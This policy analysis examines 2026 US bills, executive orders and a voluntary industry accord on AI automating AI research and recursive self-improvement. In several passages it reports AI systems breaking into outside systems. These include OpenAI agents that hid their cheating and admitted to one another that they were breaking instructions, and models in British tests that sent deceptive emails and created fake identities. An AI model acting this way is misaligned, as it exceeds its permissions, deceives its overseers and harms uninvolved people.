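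If incident reports had been compulsory, the government would have learned of the Hugging Face break-in soon after OpenAI did. Such reports would be less useful for tracking automated research, because a company can hand most of its research to AI without any incident. Access to a model 45 days before release would also come too late to show what the model had already been doing inside the company.

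Cruz said he shared the concern about safety but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal answer to differing state laws, and he described AI as a race with China. He also warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". That warning had merit, since Warner's bill did not yet have a number and unanimous consent would have skipped the usual committee work.

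But the slower route had also stalled. Cruz was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill and no committee would act before the November election. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked why anyone should trust companies preparing for enormous stock market flotations to regulate themselves. That day the White House chose voluntary commitments from the companies instead.

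### Where the bills stood, and the proposal for a joint committee

Neither the House nor the Senate had voted on any of these bills when Congress left for the election. The Monitoring Act (H.R. 10180) had one co-sponsor, Harrigan, and no recorded votes, according to PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*. Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote on S. 2938, Lieu was still promoting the kill-switch bill, and Warner promised to keep pushing his own bill. Cruz and Klobuchar had not agreed on a text. Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act before its recess.

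The election left open what kind of law Congress might pass. In mid-November the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) described two possible coalitions: progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who wanted to constrain the technology companies and the pace of AI, and more pragmatic members of both parties who wanted to strengthen American leadership and spread the use of AI. The Monitoring Act could appeal to both, since better measurements are useful whether one wants to slow AI or speed it up. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

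That month the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposed bringing the work together under a joint select committee, a group of House and Senate members appointed for a particular task. The proposal, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, called the potential threat from automated AI R&D serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Lieu had privately suggested a House version to Democratic leaders in September, in case they won back the chamber.

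A joint committee would suit this subject because responsibility for AI is scattered across Congress. Committees on commerce, the judiciary, oversight, homeland security and competition with China have each heard part of the evidence, and witnesses have repeated the same forecasts to members who did not know what the other committees had asked. A single committee could build expertise and question the companies repeatedly. If Congress gave it subpoena power, it could also demand the internal figures that companies would share only voluntarily under the Monitoring Act.

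Creating such a committee would require agreement between the House and Senate, which had been hard to reach on AI. The committee could also fail to agree on anything, like the joint select committee that Congress set up in 2011 to reduce the federal deficit. Existing committees also rarely like giving up control of an important subject.

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, preferred a bipartisan commission with members from government and the private sector, like those that Congress used after the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Outside experts could contribute knowledge that few legislators have. But the 9/11 Commission took about 20 months to report. A commission that began in early 2027 and took as long would finish after March 2028, OpenAI's date for an automated researcher. Baird wanted some steps immediately, including a requirement for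 independent reviewers inside the companies.

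## Bills to ban self-improving AI and superintelligence

Two proposals from September 2026 would make it a crime for a company to hand its research over to AI, or at least forbid it until the government had set rules. The monitoring and evaluation bills would still allow it. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Five days later, CNBC reported that Ro Khanna, who had questioned Jack Clark at the 2025 select committee hearing, planned his own bill, the Human Control Over AI Act.

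### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines in two ways: as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and as a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition. It included any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have covered AGI, and arguably some chatbots already on sale. The later wording, "most" tasks, sets a higher bar, but there is no agreed list of human cognitive tasks from which to count a majority.

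A separate clause of the bill covers automated AI research. It would ban systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, according to Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026), which quotes the text. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. The ban expressly covers internal deployment, which SB 53's transparency reports do not.

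Work on other advanced AI would stop temporarily. The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing anything to the public.

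The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. But it would take time to set up, so if the ban on precursor traits took effect as quickly as the pause, prosecutors and courts would at first have to decide for themselves whether a model could "greatly accelerate" research. Checking compliance with the pause would be easier, because a company can calculate roughly how many operations it used.

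Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the firm. By contrast, the maximum penalty for a company under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

Of the three prohibitions, only the pause has a clear way to end, and that depends on politics as much as safety. A president could help end it by quickly staffing the department with people who would write lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The ban on precursor traits appears to continue after the pause ends. If so, a company with a charter would still have to remove any such trait, and the department could not allow automated research even if it judged that the research had become safe enough.

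### The Human Control Over AI Act

Khanna's bill would ban less, and its ban would be easier to lift. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill from a summary that Khanna gave CNBC. The bill would forbid models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity.

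A new federal agency would make that decision and license both the training and the deployment of models. Independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to it. This oversight goes well beyond the outside checks Khanna asked Clark about in 2025. The auditors would also make his ban easier to enforce than one that relied on companies to report themselves, because someone working on site would probably notice if a model started training its successor.

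According to the summary, employees could face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. An engineer can understand these offences more easily than a ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. But if "deploying" means releasing a model to customers, a company that ran a self-improving model only on its own computers might break the ban without anyone committing a crime. To prevent this, the final text would need to define internal use as deployment.

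Khanna said he based the bill on conversations with AI safety nonprofits, including METR and MIRI, not on what AI executives had asked for.

### The companies' statements as evidence

Sanders based much of his case on the executives' own statements. According to Common Dreams, he argued that company leaders publicly admit they do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control, so it was irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. This is a reasonable argument because the companies can't easily deny a danger they have publicly described.

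Sanders had used the same approach in March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quoted Elon Musk, who said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. It also cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. The September bill would pause American development without waiting for other countries, so the statements by Hassabis and Amodei support the sponsors' fears more than the pause they propose.

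The sponsors also claimed more than the companies did about what AI could already do. In the press release for the bill, they wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which makes it sound as if full automation had already arrived. By the companies' own accounts, people still directed the research and full automation was a forecast. Some news coverage had exaggerated similarly. In June, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (Isidore, 2026) reported the company's essay on self-improvement under a headline about a "global freeze", although Favaro and Clark had asked for the ability to slow down if competitors verifiably did the same.

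Besides forecasts, Sanders cited the Hugging Face break-in, during which the OpenAI agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The break-in is much firmer evidence than a prediction, but it concerns companies' control over their models and gives little indication of how soon those models will build better ones.

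Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and objected to gambling on it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. These employees wanted considerably more than *Pacing the Frontier* had requested.

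If the forecasts are wrong, a ban on superintelligence would do little harm, because nobody will be able to build it. The pause and the ban on precursor traits would be disruptive either way, because they would stop work that companies are doing now. Those two parts of the bill need much better evidence, as well as definitions that identify the dangerous work.

### Three tests of the definitions

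Recursive self-improvement is hard to define in law because it consists of ordinary engineering tasks. Examples are the easiest way to see whether the two bills could separate it from the rest of AI development.

By 2026, engineers at the leading companies normally used models to write training code, which they read and corrected before running it. Khanna's ban would probably not apply to such a model, since people decide what to change and the model is not improving itself. The effect of the Sanders-Casar bill depends on what "automate" means. If it refers to the whole process of AI research, the model would be legal unless it "greatly" accelerates that process. If automating part of the process is enough, the model would be illegal. The engineers' review makes no difference in either case, because the bill bans a capacity, which a model has whether or not anyone checks its work.

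Suppose a model tunes its successor overnight. It chooses the training data, runs the training and keeps the version that scores best, and the new model replaces the old one in the morning without anyone reviewing the work. This is close to what people fear, and the Sanders-Casar bill would very likely cover it. Khanna's bill might not, because a company's lawyer could argue that the model had improved a different model and not itself, and that one round of improvement is not recursive. The ban would then apply only once the successor had started on its own successor, which may be too late. The company could also have an engineer click "approve" each morning and say that a human was in charge. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act has the same weakness because it does not define human review.

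The last example is automated hyperparameter search, in which a program trains a model many times with different settings, such as how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of data, and keeps the settings that work best. Researchers used it long before chatbots existed. The program doesn't get better at searching, so it does not improve itself, and Khanna's ban should not apply to it. But it does automate part of AI research. Under a literal reading of the Sanders-Casar bill, its legality could depend on whether such a simple program counts as an AI system, or on whether a court believed that it "could lead to" superintelligence.

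The Hawley-Blumenthal evaluation bill, S. 2938, defines the danger more narrowly. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would have the government assess systems that might modify themselves to get around human control. None of the three examples would clearly meet that description. Neither would a model that did all of a company's research on the company's instructions, although that could be the start of an intelligence explosion.

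Legislators might do better to regulate a specific act than a trait. For example, they could forbid companies to start a training run above a certain size if AI designed it and no qualified person examined the plan. Hyperparameter search on small models and code that engineers review would be legal, but the overnight tuning would be illegal if it used enough computing power. Inspectors could check computing records and ask the reviewer to explain the plan. The rule would not cover improvements that need little computing power, and companies would still argue about what counts as examining a plan, but engineers would at least know what was forbidden.

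### Would the ban cover today's AI?

Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already built. He points out that the sponsors themselves describe today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers, and both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. He concedes that people could debate whether the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but he argues that deciding whether AI can "automate" research requires no such judgment.

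He is right about the wording if automating part of the research is enough. The word "possess" makes the problem worse. Taken literally, it could criminalize anyone who had downloaded a capable model that could deceive people, including a safety researcher who wanted to study the deception.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. The pause applies only above a threshold of computing power, but the ban on precursor traits seems to have no such threshold. The sponsors could also answer that they intend to stop today's most advanced systems. Sanders said that when you are racing towards a cliff, "You hit the brakes." If so, Schlangen has described the bill accurately, and the disagreement is about whether today's models are dangerous enough to justify it.

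His complaint that the bill punishes systems for what they could do, rather than for harm they have done, is less persuasive. Governments ban the private possession of nuclear weapons without waiting for someone to use one. The comparison with nuclear weapons still fails, because inspectors can measure enriched uranium but there is no accepted measure of how far a model can automate research.

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. There is good reason to include it, since executives could otherwise protect themselves by never testing what their models can do. But with a definition this loose, an engineer might go to prison for misjudging what "greatly" means. Even some people who worry about superintelligence had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser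 of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking it seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Would rivals abroad continue?

The most common objection to any American ban is that China would keep developing AI. Responding to Sanders's earlier call for a moratorium, the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argued that China was not slowing down. President Trump explicitly described superintelligence as a race at the United Nations in the week the bill came out, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

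The sponsors' bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. Sanders urged Trump to raise the matter with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Khanna wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", and in his own bill he asks the administration to pursue enforceable agreements and targeted export controls.

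These plans for getting China to stop do not cover what the United States should do if China refuses. Roll Call reported that Casar acknowledged the objection to a domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". His reply is a good argument for binding rules at home, but it does not address China.

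The sponsors could have given a better reply by pointing out that Trump also said the United States was leading China "by a lot". If so, American companies are the most likely to build superintelligence first, and pausing them would delay the nearest danger and give negotiators some time. Export controls on chips could lengthen the delay but not make it permanent. If Chinese developers caught up and kept going, an American ban would not protect Americans from a system that escaped control in China, and the United States would have given up some of its bargaining power.

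One compromise would be to pass the ban now but have it take effect only when China adopted a similar one. This would meet the condition Hassabis and Amodei had set. It would also leave American development unrestricted during talks, so someone who expects automated research within two years might reject it.

### The narrower ban

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and in November Casar began to promote a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement (RSI). The day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. In an interview with the podcast *Machine Gods*, released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be "a really important priority" for the new Congress and might even attract Republicans. He wanted the restriction to last "until we have better control on the situation", which is closer to Khanna's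 temporary ban than to the permanent one in Casar's original bill.

A short bill would avoid the fight over a new Cabinet department and leave most AI products alone, but its effect would depend almost entirely on how it defined what it banned. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

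## The White House in 2026: secret model tests, a refusal to slow down and a voluntary accord

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models, which he could do without Congress. His main concern was hacking. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the administration's approach to AI had shifted after Anthropic's Mythos emerged, and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the worry in Washington.

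### The order of 2 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is mostly about defending computer networks. Trump gave officials 30 days to begin strengthening military and civilian government systems. He told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. He also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

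Under the part on frontier models, officials set a threshold on a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can let the government use it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose.

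Those 30 days come before the limited release, so the public launch could be later. But developers don't have to take part, and Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

An earlier outline had asked for 90 days. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that the White House pulled a similar plan in May after David Sacks, by then the former AI czar, raised concerns about its effect on the industry. The shorter period was the biggest difference between the two versions. Much of the rest probably stayed the same, since Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May.

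There was a reasonable case for the cut. Developers overtake one another every few months, so a 90-day wait could use up much of the time a model is among the most advanced. The wait would also keep a model that is good at finding software flaws from the hospitals and banks that need to fix those flaws.

Whether 30 days is enough depends on what the testers want to know. A prepared team can run many hacking tests in a month. Finding out whether AI is speeding up a developer's research takes longer. METR needed about 11 weeks to study this at Anthropic, using interviews and internal data. Even with 90 days, the government could not have done the same under these terms, because the order offers access to models but not to a company's staff or records.

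The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the delay and the softer wording supported a common view that technology executives hold "an astonishing sway" over the executive branch. CSIS also saw signs of a struggle inside the administration over which agencies would lead the work, and thought the struggle could undermine that work.

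Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency share the lead on frontier models, in consultation with several others. These include NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but the order does not name CAISI itself. The government was also short of staff for the work. Defense One reported that the Tech Force, a technical recruitment programme that the order told officials to expand, had hired just 10 people by late May.

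### A framework that only the companies had seen

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to turn the order into a working framework. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the framework (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The administration did not plan to publish it, and CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished.

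Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. They said it covers closed-source models (which the public cannot download) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies were to hand over models as close to launch as possible, and a mix of officials would review them.

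Models that anyone can download appear to be exempt from the review. This could help the companies that release them, but some of those companies feared that customers would prefer a closed model that looked government-approved. The exemption also leaves out releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese developers that worry Washington most. A voluntary American process could not have bound them anyway, and CAISI can test downloadable models without asking permission.

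Nolan reported no official reason for keeping the framework private. It is easy to defend hiding the test questions and the exact threshold, because a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a hostile government could learn which abilities American officials feared most. Those risks don't justify hiding who conducts the reviews or how the government picks the companies that get early access.

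Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations made roughly this argument in a letter to Trump on 9 September. They asked him to release the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that he might have to withhold some parts. The signatories ranged from the liberal Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government.

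They gave several reasons. The process could give officials power to restrict the public's access to important technology. Rules known only to the largest companies might entrench those companies. And Congress was trying to write its own law on frontier AI without knowing what the administration had already arranged. The last reason is especially strong, because the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act could not tell whether the audits they proposed would repeat the government's tests or fill gaps in them.

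Opponents of regulation were unhappy too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors, which he expected to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. The order explicitly rules out licensing, but Thierer's concern is plausible because a company may feel unable to launch without a government review if large customers come to expect one. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's co-sponsor, wanted a civilian agency in charge so that people could see and question its decisions.

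### Does anyone test for automated AI research?

The June order calls for tests of hacking ability and does not mention AI doing AI research. The framework's category of national security risks could be broad enough to include it, but outsiders cannot tell because no definition has been published. CAISI may also examine models' ability to do AI research under its own agreements with developers. It has no legal duty to do so, though the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would create one. The coalition's letter did not mention AI doing AI research.

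Hacking tests would probably identify many of the relevant models by accident. A model that can find flaws in unfamiliar software and write working attacks is usually a very good programmer, and much of AI research is programming. But its score would not show whether it could choose worthwhile experiments or interpret their results, or how much of this work the developer was already letting it do.

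Another problem is that the review, like the tests in the Monitoring Act, comes just before release, so it would miss months of earlier internal use and any prototype that the company never meant to release.

Under one reported provision, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, log access in detail and limit their employees' use of it. Nolan took this to suggest that a company might have to restrict its own staff while the government evaluated the model. If she is right, a developer could have to use a new model less for research for up to a month. A company that relied heavily on the model might be reluctant to volunteer it for review, or might wait to do so until it had a better one.

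Recent British tests show why officials would want tight security. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during hacking evaluations in July, such as creating fake identities on the programming site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, but its researchers did not fully understand why the models targeted real people and organisations.

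### The call to slow down

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other chief executives called for slower development of frontier AI. This went further than the July statement, in which employees had asked the government to support tools for managing the pace. Amodei also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety.

Trump rejected slowing down on 13 and 14 September. Sacks replied that any company was free to slow down by itself, but that the companies should not get a waiver to do it together.

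Sacks was right about the basic law. A court could treat a joint delay like any other agreement to restrict output, but a company that delays its own model has made no agreement. Good intentions are a weak defence, as the Supreme Court showed in 1978 when it ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The court rejected the society's argument that the ban protected public safety.

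But Sacks offered the companies only a freedom they already had. Suppose two developers would both prefer to spend an extra six months on safety. If only one waits, it loses customers and perhaps its best researchers, and the other's model is still released on the original date. So both keep going. Amodei wanted help because of this problem, which permission to act alone does not solve.

Sacks still had reason to be suspicious, because companies allowed to coordinate on safety may also coordinate on other things, and all the leading developers would benefit from spending less on their race. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion. But a joint slowdown could also hurt the leaders by giving smaller and foreign rivals time to catch up. It is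 hard to say which effect would be larger without knowing who the slowdown would cover and for how long.

Amodei asked for a "narrow" waiver, but one that carried little risk of collusion would also do little to slow the companies down. It could let them share the results of safety tests, warn each other about incidents and compare methods of containing models. To slow down, they would have to agree on when to train or release their models, and a waiver covering those decisions would let them coordinate on matters central to their competition.

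Legislation would avoid much of the difficulty. If Congress required every large developer to complete the same tests before using a model for research, none would need an agreement with its competitors. The government could also require them to slow down without letting them negotiate the terms in private. But the president opposed both new legislation and a slowdown, so a company that wanted to be more cautious had to accept the competitive disadvantage alone.

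### The accord of 29 September

Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met the executives at the White House on 29 September, the day Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's safety bill in the Senate. The meeting produced a short document called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Trump, Amodei, Elon Musk for xAI, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a keynote at the company's developer conference that day.

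Each company promised to set up "four layers of controls and audits", described in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
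2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies already use a similar arrangement for their finances, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. The model is sensible because it gives several groups a chance to catch a mistake. But financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed standards, the company publishes the results, and executives can go to prison for falsifying them. The accord has no equivalent standards or penalties. The accord's auditors report to the board, and descriptions of the document mention no duty to publish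 their findings or send them to the government.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, linked the wording about unintended access to incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, three of the signatories. In August, Meta had become the third of them to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during testing.

#### What it says about self-improvement

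None of the detailed accounts of the accord mentions recursive self-improvement or the automation of AI research, although the companies had spent two years forecasting it and OpenAI had announced its AI research intern three weeks before.

The first layer could still be useful here, because it covers training as well as deployment. A company that took it seriously would monitor its models' capabilities long before release, and could choose to include the ability to do AI research. Anthropic already has a threshold for that ability. But another company could monitor only hacking, biology and chemistry and reasonably claim to have kept its promise.

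The term "alignment" is also open to interpretation. A developer whose unreleased model runs most of its experiments would need to know whether the model was running them honestly, and the accord gives the developer a reason to check. The accord does not require the developer to keep people in charge of the research, or to disclose when they no longer are.

#### Who would enforce it

Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, he argued that the companies had every reason to behave because their businesses were at stake, and he expected them to police one another. Johnson described the accord as a statement of principles and standards that would bring oversight and transparency. It created no legal duties, and CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’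 AI development* (2026) noted that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

The argument from self-interest has some merit. A company whose models hack its customers will lose business, and Amodei, Zuckerberg and the others would be embarrassed to break a promise they had signed beside the president. The incentive is weaker for automated research done in private, because customers cannot punish a risk they do not know about. If the worst forecasts were right, the damage would also fall on far more people than the company's shareholders.

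The New York Times reported that same day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report shows another weakness in the accord, whose second layer calls for companies to empower an internal team. OpenAI already had employees who saw the danger, but they couldn't overrule their bosses. An independent board committee could help if such a team could reach it directly, though the accord leaves that to each company.

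Courts may do more of the enforcement than the signatories. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faced a proposed class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that a model's autonomy did not excuse the company. Anthropic had warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thought the only way to reduce the danger was to combine legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. However, lawsuits mostly come after someone has been harmed, and they do little about a risk still building inside a company.

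Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would catch people who misused AI. Duball noted that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers. The commission would be the natural agency to pursue a company that advertised that it followed the accord and then ignored it.

The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Sacks, who was still advising Trump, wrote that, thanks to the president, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, and Amodei said that how to address AI's "very real risks" was still under discussion.

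The companies also promised to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improved. Two weeks after Trump and Sacks turned down Amodei's requests, the president was encouraging the same competitors to hold safety talks. Talks about test methods are unlikely to break antitrust law, but the president's signature does not protect the companies if they discuss release dates. The accord may have given Amodei part of the cooperation he wanted, but without the legal protection or a slowdown.

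### Calling all AI "super intelligence"

A few hours before the accord became public, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He also asked Congress to put the term into law. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that he was inaugurating "The Era of Super Intelligence".

The change makes an already confusing debate harder to follow. Researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than people, but under the new usage an agency could apply nearly the same word to a mail-sorting program. Six days before the change, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. If Congress adopted Trump's term, a voter could easily think Sanders and Casar wanted to ban all AI.

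Careful definitions can keep the two meanings apart in law, and the Sanders-Casar bill includes its own. Confusing them probably does more harm in public debate. When a president says that America has super intelligence and that it is going well, he appears to have answered the people who warn about superintelligence, even though he may be talking about chatbots.

### The Super Intelligence Force

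At the September meeting, Trump suggested that a committee of about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October, Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that he had chosen Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The Force was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

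The Force has a term of 120 days, which would end at the beginning of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. That is little time for a group with such a broad list of people to consult. It is long enough to recommend a policy, but the Force would have to be extended or replaced to supervise companies whose models keep changing.

Clayton had some relevant experience. As director of national intelligence he coordinates the American spy agencies, which could look for signs that Chinese developers were automating their research, as Jack Clark had urged in 2025. Combs (2026), in *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*, noted that he had also chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission regulates financial markets and makes companies that sell shares to the public disclose serious risks to investors, so Clayton knew how a government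 can demand information from companies without running them. He was new to the intelligence job, and his Senate confirmation hearing had taken place only in mid-July.

The choice also placed AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies, a direction Trahan had criticised in August. Intelligence officials are used to protecting secrets and watching foreign rivals, which is different from measuring automated research at American companies. The results of such measurements would be most useful to Congress if members could discuss them openly.

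Clayton took over a policy that already divided the administration. One faction, whose best-known member was Sacks, prioritized speed and had helped stop the first version of the June order. Officials concerned with national security wanted to see powerful models before their release, and agencies had competed to lead that work. The Force had a mandate to consult almost everyone, but this did not settle which side should prevail when a test result gave reason to delay a launch.

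### The argument over fixed rules

The administration's best reason for avoiding legislation is that AI changes faster than the law. On the day of the accord, Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. He added that consensus was elusive.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations shows how a fixed limit on computing power can become outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes one estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result threefold each year. After two years, a developer could match the capability of a model at the threshold with about a ninth of the computing power, or roughly 1.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, and the rule would not cover the new model. A legislature that wrote the threshold into a statute in 2025 would have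 to keep revising it.

Companies can revise a voluntary standard more quickly than a binding one, and their engineers know the models best. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. Trump also worried about falling behind in the AI race, and rules that do not bind Chinese developers could slow only their American competitors.

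Critics can accept most of this and still want a law. Congress could make testing and reporting mandatory and let an agency update the details, much as Trump had told officials to "develop and maintain" a benchmark for hacking. Some duties would still make sense in 2030 whichever models were in use, such as a requirement that companies report how much of their research is done by AI without human review.

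Voluntary standards can also go out of date, because the companies they apply to decide when to tighten them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should rely so heavily on self-policing when hacking incidents would have greater consequences as models improved. In its response to the August framework, ARI objected that a rulebook for protecting the public could not work if only technology companies knew what was in it.

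Trump gave reporters a simpler reason for relying on the companies, saying that models were so complex that it was "very hard" for outsiders to come in and examine them. Few people outside the industry have the expertise. But the accord he had just signed depends on outside auditors examining models, and METR's researchers had already begun to do so at Anthropic.

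## Britain, China and the United Nations in late 2026

Two months after Trump signed his accord with the companies, British prime minister Andy Burnham called automated AI research a danger that governments had to face together. He was speaking on 30 November 2026 to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he thought the world could be approaching a moment when AI development involved "little or no human at all". AI could then improve itself without human direction, in ways people might not understand or be able to control. He used the developers' term, recursive self-improvement, and spoke of a "dangerous tipping point".

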